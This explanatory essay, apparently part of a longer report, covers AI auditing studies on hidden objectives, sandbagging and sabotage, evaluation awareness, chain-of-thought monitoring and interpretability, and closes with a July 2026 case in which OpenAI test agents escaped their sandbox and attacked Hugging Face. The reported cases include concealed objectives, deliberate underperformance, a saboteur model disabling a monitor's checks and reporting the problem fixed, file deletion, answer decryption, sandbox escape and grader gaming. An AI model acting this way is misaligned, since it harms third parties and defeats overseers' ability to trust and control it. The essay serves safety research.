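The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. A reward model is a second AI model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, in place of the people whose preferences it has learned to imitate. Its scores contain errors, so a model trained on them may learn to exploit the errors instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even in dishes where nobody would want it. The training had three stages:

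1. The researchers continued the model's pre-training on made-up documents that described the 52 errors as facts about reward models.
2. They rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors, but never for exploiting the other five.
3. They trained it not to disclose the objective when someone tried to draw it out.

The five unrewarded errors tested whether the model had learned an objective or only a list of habits. After training, it exploited those five as well, although it had only read about them. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this. The five errors served the same purpose as the new maze in the thought experiment about red doors.

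The result supports the summary that the model does what it believes reward models rate highly. It does not show that the model searches internally for ways to do this, which it would have to do to be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### The blind audit

Three of the teams had a copy of the model and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included questioning the model in unusual ways, searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective.

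One successful line of inquiry combined all three. The investigators first noticed odd additions in the model's answers, such as the chocolate. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into parts that often match recognisable concepts, and found parts connected with the errors of reward models. They searched the training data for that idea and found the made-up documents, which explained the additions they had already seen and listed others to look for in the model's answers.

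Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference, since the teams may also have differed in skill. After the game, Marks and colleagues, who already knew the hidden objective, tried eight techniques. One that needed no access to the model's internals was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect.

### Questions, training data and weights

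In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent investigated a model that recommended bottled water far too often. An auditor who could only question such a model might notice the recommendations, reword the questions and estimate how often bottled water comes up. This would show that the behaviour exists, but not what causes it. The model may have absorbed a lot of advertising, or it may favour whatever costs the user more, in which case it will also do harmful things unrelated to water. Even after a thousand unremarkable answers, the auditor would know little about how the model responds to questions they had not thought to ask.

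Training data can help an auditor identify the cause of a behaviour. If the auditor found thousands of documents praising bottled water, the advertising explanation would become much more likely, and the documents might suggest other behaviours to test. Finding none would be weaker evidence against that explanation, because a model can learn something that no document states.

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. An auditor who has them can examine the activity inside the model while it answers, alter that activity, or train the model further and see what changes. This can reveal a concept that the model used to produce an ordinary-looking answer. The auditor still has to work out what the activity means and show by experiment that it affects the model's behaviour.

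### Audits by AI agents

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, and there are few experts to recruit. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore announced AI agents that conduct audits. One agent attempted the auditing game that Marks and colleagues had set for human teams, and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to keep pursuing its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling the findings of many copies probably lost some right answers. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

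A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and faked solutions to programming tests.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests, into four models, using a different method for each, which made 56 models. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

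| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes varied passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. With the honesty tool, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent also left other tools unused. One let it ask a model to continue a passage, but the agent had to write the passage itself, and in two thirds of its attempts it never used the tool.

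Access to the weights helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when somebody raised specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw internal activity related to AI governance, questioned the model about policy and succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 with the tool that wrote passages for the model to continue, and that tool did not need the weights.

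How a model had learned its behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. The best tool succeeded about 85% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It averaged 58% overall, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on the same models than any of these tools achieved, using an add-on that trains a model to describe what it has learned. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes tests with planted objectives such as promoting an invented brand of mousse. The internal feature that matched the objective ranked first in all six runs. This was easier than a blind audit, because the researchers already knew in which texts the model pursued the objective and compared them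 with texts in which it did not.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They had trained three of the five models tested to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of these three made the monitor's checks return nothing and reported the problem fixed. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher read the agent's reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and within two hours classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time.

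In its summary and scores, the agent singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but those flags were lost when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, much as an average loss can hide a rare dangerous response. The test covers only the easy case, because the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their sabotage.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

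Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model deliberately does badly on these tests, known as sandbagging, developers may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by researchers at UK AISI, that tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless a prompt contained a password. The team could use the password to prove that these two models still had the ability. The other three models were harmless, though two had distracting habits such as piling up double negatives.

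A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were underperforming. It could read transcripts, try new prompts and examine internal activity, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was underperforming, and the only model it considered fit for release was in fact underperforming.

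In a second phase the investigators had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Showing the model they had wrongly cleared a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and they changed their verdict. They finished with two of five verdicts right, while coin tosses would average two and a half. They had run out of time to train one model at all and to try the relevant task on another. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have corrected both verdicts. AISI counts ten detection methods across the exercise, but the researchers tried some of them only after they knew the answers.

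The extra training was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on one correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Developers assessing how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because they can give every model the extra training before measuring its abilities. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term, but caution that underperformance controlled by a password may be easier to bypass than underperformance a model arrives at by its own reasoning.

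### Auditing the work instead of the model

An overseer can also audit what a system has produced. This matters more as developers hand safety research to AI agents, whose errors could make the next model look safer than it is. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) used a human expert to stand in for a future AI saboteur. The expert ran ten new experiments honestly, then reran them aiming to reach a wrong conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged projects.

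Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of these projects. For each audit they had 90 minutes, the full record of the work, help from AI and permission to run their own experiments. They estimated the probability of sabotage and tried to identify the faults. The table's middle column gives the chance that an audit of a sabotaged project produced a higher estimate than an audit of an honest one. Guessing would give 50%.

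| Auditor | Sabotaged project rated more suspicious | Planted faults fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% |

The people's 59% was not clearly better than chance. The AI models could not run experiments but were probably still better than the people at naming faults, though the sample was too small to be sure. Different auditors found different faults. In one project, four of five people fully identified the same serious fault, but none of them noticed two other equally serious ones.

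Auditors with this record would raise far too many false alarms in ordinary use. At one possible cut-off, they flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. If ten projects in 1,000 were sabotaged, they would flag about five of those and 307 of the 990 honest projects, so only about one in 60 flagged projects would actually be sabotaged. One expert did all the sabotage, and another saboteur might be easier or harder to catch. The expert had also already seen the honest results of each experiment, an advantage that a real saboteur might lack.

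### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

All these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, because nobody can count what an audit missed without knowing what was there. The argument for taking the results seriously is that some planted objectives are close to what ordinary training might produce. Developers train models on scores from reward models, which make errors, so a model could learn to exploit those errors without anyone intending it. Auditing agents tested on planted behaviours have also found unplanned ones. Anthropic reports that one of its agents found several in Claude 4, including a drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss".

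The argument against planting an objective is that doing so may make it unusually easy to find. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, documents in the training data explicitly described the errors. An objective that a model picked up by accident, like seeking red in the maze, might not appear in any document. Planting also usually involves brief training on one subject, which can leave strong traces inside the model.

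Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this second possibility. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, often made the quirk harder to read from the model's internal activity. Quirks learned by imitating another model were generally even harder to read. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

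A planted fault could also be harder to find than one that arose on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in text that an investigator could read. A model that underperformed strategically, without such training, might reveal this in its written reasoning.

The success rate on planted objectives could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones, which makes it a poor forecast. Using these tests to compare tools is somewhat safer, but even the comparisons can change with the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which helped on their easier models often made the agent perform worse on the harder ones. They recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which ways come closest to the real problem.

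### What outside auditors may see and publish

Outside auditors depend on the company they are auditing for access. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR was not looking for a hidden objective, but an outside team doing so would face similar restrictions. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests.

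METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of publication. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

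The terms do not always have this effect. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and those models' unedited chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Private access can also give an auditor grounds to disagree with the company in public. Anthropic showed METR an unpublished version of its August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

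In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. The company argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, so the best arrangement is for evaluators to see it and publish reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders would be relying on opaque judgement.

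Cotra's objection is the stronger one for now. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants work to published standards, and another accountant given the same books should reach much the same result. Nothing comparable exists for audits of an AI model's aims. Better access makes the auditor's conclusion more reliable, but other experts can correct a mistaken auditor only if they can see the evidence.

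### Predicting from an objective

A successful audit replaces a long list of predicted actions with one description of what the model is trying to do. An auditor who knew that the model in the 2025 game did whatever it believed reward models liked could have used the made-up documents to predict the five behaviours that nobody had rewarded. The auditor could have expected chocolate in the model's next recipe without being able to predict the full text. Such a description may be more useful to an overseer deciding whether to release a model than exact predictions of a few thousand replies, because it also applies to requests nobody has tested.

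The description does not cover how often or how competently the model will act on its objective. Finding one objective does not rule out a second, just as the auditors who found one serious fault in a research project missed two others. Further training could also change the objective, so the finding applies only to the version the auditors examined.

An audit that finds nothing leaves more uncertainty than one that finds a hidden objective. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit never raises a false alarm and finds 58% of them, the rate for the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. The audit would miss 42 and pass all 900 models without a hidden objective, so a model that passed would still have a 42 in 942 chance of having one, or about 4.5%, compared with 10% before the audit. A second audit would reduce this further only if it could find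 what the first missed, and an agent with the same tools tends to miss the same behaviours.

These figures also depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way during an audit as it does in use. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not yet tested saboteurs that can recognise an audit. Such a model might behave well throughout the two-hour audit and resume its sabotage once in use.

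## Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity before release

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. An overseer needs to know how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

Both questions arose with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model often produced remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, includes findings from two outside groups. UK AISI found that an early version produced such remarks unprompted in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous remarks in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception on tasks where other models had rates of up to 12%, but it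 could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

Many of the scenarios were strange enough that a person would have suspected a test too. In a typical one, a model finds evidence of its own misconduct just before a maintenance window in which nobody will log deletions.

A developer could count misconduct only in conversations where the model doesn't mention being tested, but this works only if the model says so whenever it recognises a test. When AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, even though it mentioned being tested far more often. The earlier models may have recognised tests without saying so. To look for such unspoken recognition, Anthropic examined Sonnet 4.5's internal activity.

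### Activations and probes

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text the model processes. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations, and a single one rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

A linear probe is a formula that predicts one fact from the activations, such as whether the text describes a test. It multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total into a probability. Real probes use thousands of activations, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0, and the offset is −1. The score is

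0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) + 1.0 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.0

and the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) ≈ 0.73

Researchers fit the formula's weights to texts they have already labelled as tests or ordinary requests. They then measure its errors on labelled texts not used in the fitting. Suppose they try the probe on 100 tests and 100 ordinary requests, and flag any text that it gives a probability above 0.7 of being a test. The probe might catch 80 of the tests and wrongly flag 10 of the ordinary requests. With a cut-off of 0.5, it might catch 95 but wrongly flag 30. An ROC curve plots these two rates at every cut-off, showing how false alarms increase as the probe catches more tests.

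These error rates apply only to texts similar to those in the sample. If all the tests in the sample mention invented companies and none of the ordinary requests do, the probe may have learned to detect invented companies rather than tests.

An accurate probe could show that a model recognises a test, but not that this recognition affects its behaviour. Similarly, a good enough brain scan might reveal which typeface an exam candidate is reading, even though the typeface has no effect on the answers. To find out whether the recognition has an effect, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

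### What changed inside Sonnet 4.5

Probes find only what researchers have thought to label, so one team in the 2025 auditing game also used a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels, to help find the hidden objective. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. With just two activations, the list (3, 1) might become 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). If the feature (1, 1) is active mainly in passages from novels, researchers might label it "fiction", but that interpretation can be wrong. The sum usually only approximates the original list, so part of the model's activity goes unexplained.

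Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and used it to compare a version from early in post-training with the final model. Several features related to fakery were among the ten that strengthened most on scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct. One responded to false statements and invented terms, and others to fiction or machine-generated text. The features hardly changed on randomly chosen pre-training documents, which suggests that the model had not simply become suspicious of everything.

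For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about being in a test cannot have caused the increase there.

Some features had weakened, including one linked to harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters. Anthropic took this as a sign that part of the model's improvement was genuine.

### Suppressing the recognition

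Anthropic then altered the activations by suppressing ten features and four other patterns, one at a time. Each of the four patterns was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". To suppress a feature or pattern, Anthropic subtracted a fixed amount of it from the activations at every piece of text. In the two-number example, subtracting (1, 1) from (3, 1) leaves (2, 0), which contains no "fiction". Subtracting more than that pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real.

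| Test | Unaltered model remarked on the test | Misconduct, unaltered | Misconduct with one pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 features made the model remark on the test less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misconduct. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. This reduced the remarks by less and led to no misconduct, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result.

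In one scenario, the model played a company's assistant that had been passing confidential techniques to students. The unaltered model refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. After Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the original refusal, even though the reply showed no sign of it. However, the altered model did not reason about the deletion at all, so the intervention may also have made it think less carefully.

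Longer audits gave similar results. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained another system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The altered models mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations rather than pursuing harmful aims of their own.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour when it did not alter them. It used 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, because the final version produced too few that did not mention a test. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good conduct from misconduct only slightly better than chance, so they account for a small part of whether the model misbehaves on a given occasion.

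Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggested that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The blogger thezvi reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, arguing that the model had also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use.

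The evidence for a genuine improvement is stronger on some tests than on others. In the tempting scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time and the altered Sonnet 4.5 up to 9%. That difference of two or three responses in 100 could easily be chance, but 9% was the highest of 14 results, and most were between zero and 5%. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so the gap is too wide to be chance. None of these figures predicts how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, where such scenarios are rare and nobody is subtracting features.

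### Evaluation awareness in later models

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often identified them as tests. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company adds that it expected the model to recognise the tests even when the model did not say so.

A model that recognises a test can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

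By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always verbalise. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it recognised them as transgressions. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more than its predecessors did.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes what the company calls weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than a finding from inside the model. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common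 than the company believed.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and the November system card covers both. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is not comparable with the 2025 figures, most of which count spoken remarks.

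cheema objects that the new card offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection seems right. A recognition that makes the model slightly more careful and one that conceals serious misconduct could both produce a figure of 43%. The suppression experiments of 2025 were rough, but they did put a number on the effect.

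An outside test gives a first hint of how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares attempts at a task that offers a tempting shortcut, with and without an added line saying that the task is part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. The results come from a single task, and the author calls them very tentative. The line might also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, in which case the model was following an instruction as much as reacting to a test.

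### Chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought is much easier to read than activations because it is mostly in ordinary language. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued for keeping it readable. A network can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so on a hard enough task the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does when multiplying two seven-digit numbers on paper. An overseer can read them too. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, but it often does.

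Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. Rewarding only the final answer in training does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible, and penalising suspicious-looking reasoning may change the text without changing the behaviour. Future models might also reason in lists of numbers that no one can read. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, and to weigh this when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it.

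A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. METR repeated the experiment later that year with hints too complicated to use without working through them in steps, and the models nearly always mentioned using them.

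The two results fit Korbak and colleagues' argument. A chain of thought is good evidence about a plan that takes several steps to work out, but poor evidence about an influence that requires no reasoning. Recognising a test is often such an influence, since an odd prompt may be enough for the model to recognise one. Evaluation awareness is therefore one of the harder things to detect by reading a model's reasoning, and one of the better reasons to examine its activations as well.

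Somebody also has to read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents had gaps in July 2026. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had no good method for deciding when and how far to trust a monitor that reads reasoning.

### Why this evidence may erode

In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how long such evidence will last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and reviewed the research. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but together they led the researchers to expect a decline unless developers act.

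The study covers five sources of evidence:

- **Behaviour.** Watching only what a model does catches actions that are plainly incriminating, but it is not sufficient by itself. Evaluation awareness already threatens the validity of some audits.
- **Chain of thought.** This is currently the most informative source, and it is under significant pressure.
- **Internal activity.** Companies have begun to use linear probes in some products. More advanced methods remain experimental and could not yet make up for losses elsewhere.
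- **Memory.** Today's systems mostly store what they remember as text. Future ones might store it as numbers, or keep changing their weights after release, so that the model in use is no longer the one the auditors examined.
- **Honesty training.** Developers can train models to report their own misconduct, but it is unclear whether a model trained to confess in tests would also do so in use.

The experts disagreed on many points, including whether models will come to reason in a form other than text and whether misconduct in a staged scenario is meaningful evidence. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and publish changes in the properties that oversight depends on, and avoid designs that would destroy those properties.

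*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models, that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Whether interpretability can reveal deception

If models' reasoning becomes less informative, oversight will depend more on reading their internal activity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was hopeful about this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also warned that very powerful AI might arrive first.

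Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and deception could be in that part. A feature whose label looks right can also mislead researchers. Above all, finding no sign of deception does not show that there is none. Nanda did not think behavioural tests would be reliable either, and recommended combining several imperfect methods.

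Combining methods helps less when they fail on the same models. Suppose reading the chain of thought missed 30% of deceptive models and a probe also missed 30%. Together they would miss 9% if their failures were independent, but still 30% if the same models got past both.

The two positions have since moved closer. In December 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was instead working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) still gave interpretability a special role, because looking inside a model could in principle show what it would do in situations that nobody can test. But the essay listed it as one defence alongside training, monitoring and legislation.

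The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports both Amodei and Nanda. Examining the model's internal activity revealed an influence on its behaviour that its replies did not always show, which is the kind of discovery Amodei hoped for. But the features behind that discovery predicted very little of what the model did from one response to the next, and no one knows what else was inside the model. So far, the evidence on reliability favours Nanda's view. UK AISI judged in May 2026 that the advanced methods were still immature, so Amodei's 2027 goal looks hard to meet.

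Interpretability can change a release decision by showing that a clean test result deserves less trust than it seems to. It does not limit what a model can do after release. If an agent passes every check with a dangerous tendency intact, the damage it can do depends on which systems it can reach.

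## The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a strict version, an "oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because a clever answer might persuade its reader to do something harmful.

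*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, is about how to build a container in which developers can safely test a powerful system before they use it, even if nobody knows the system's motives or abilities. The test may itself be dangerous, because many objectives would give the system a reason to tamper with its test environment or copy itself onto the internet. The usual container today is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. A completely sealed sandbox would be a bound, and the 2021 containment theorem does not rule one out. But an agent in a sealed sandbox cannot download tools or look anything up, so many working sandboxes have openings.

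### The test and its shared service

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. It switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that the results reflect the model's full ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

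Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal package service. This service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and thousands of otherwise separate sandboxes shared it.

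### Warnings in May, June and early July

Agents were misusing the package service two months before the attack. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the internet access.

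On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. While investigating the crash, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. The company repaired the flaw they had used, removed the shared login details and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

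OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Two groups of staff had noticed the board by then. The company therefore fixed a security flaw and restarted the test without asking why its agents kept looking for such flaws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. The events below took place at Hugging Face and OpenAI between 8 and 21 July.

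| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt service and set up a new message board. |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shares them. |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at about the same time. Others extend their access. |
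| 13 | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
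| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly. |

OpenAI's alert, which concerned its own systems, came eight days after its agents first ran commands on another company's servers. By then, Hugging Face had ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, a limited amount of private data, and credentials for other systems, including the company's internal messaging. On the way, they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. On 25 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to publish details of the attack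 and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to spend a total of six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

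The agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the grader did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would check this, so they spent days looking for a way to fool a check that did not exist. Anyone predicting their actions would have had to know about this mistake as well as their objective.

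The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions to copy, while METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. METR's account seems better supported for the attack itself, because it draws on the messages and on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

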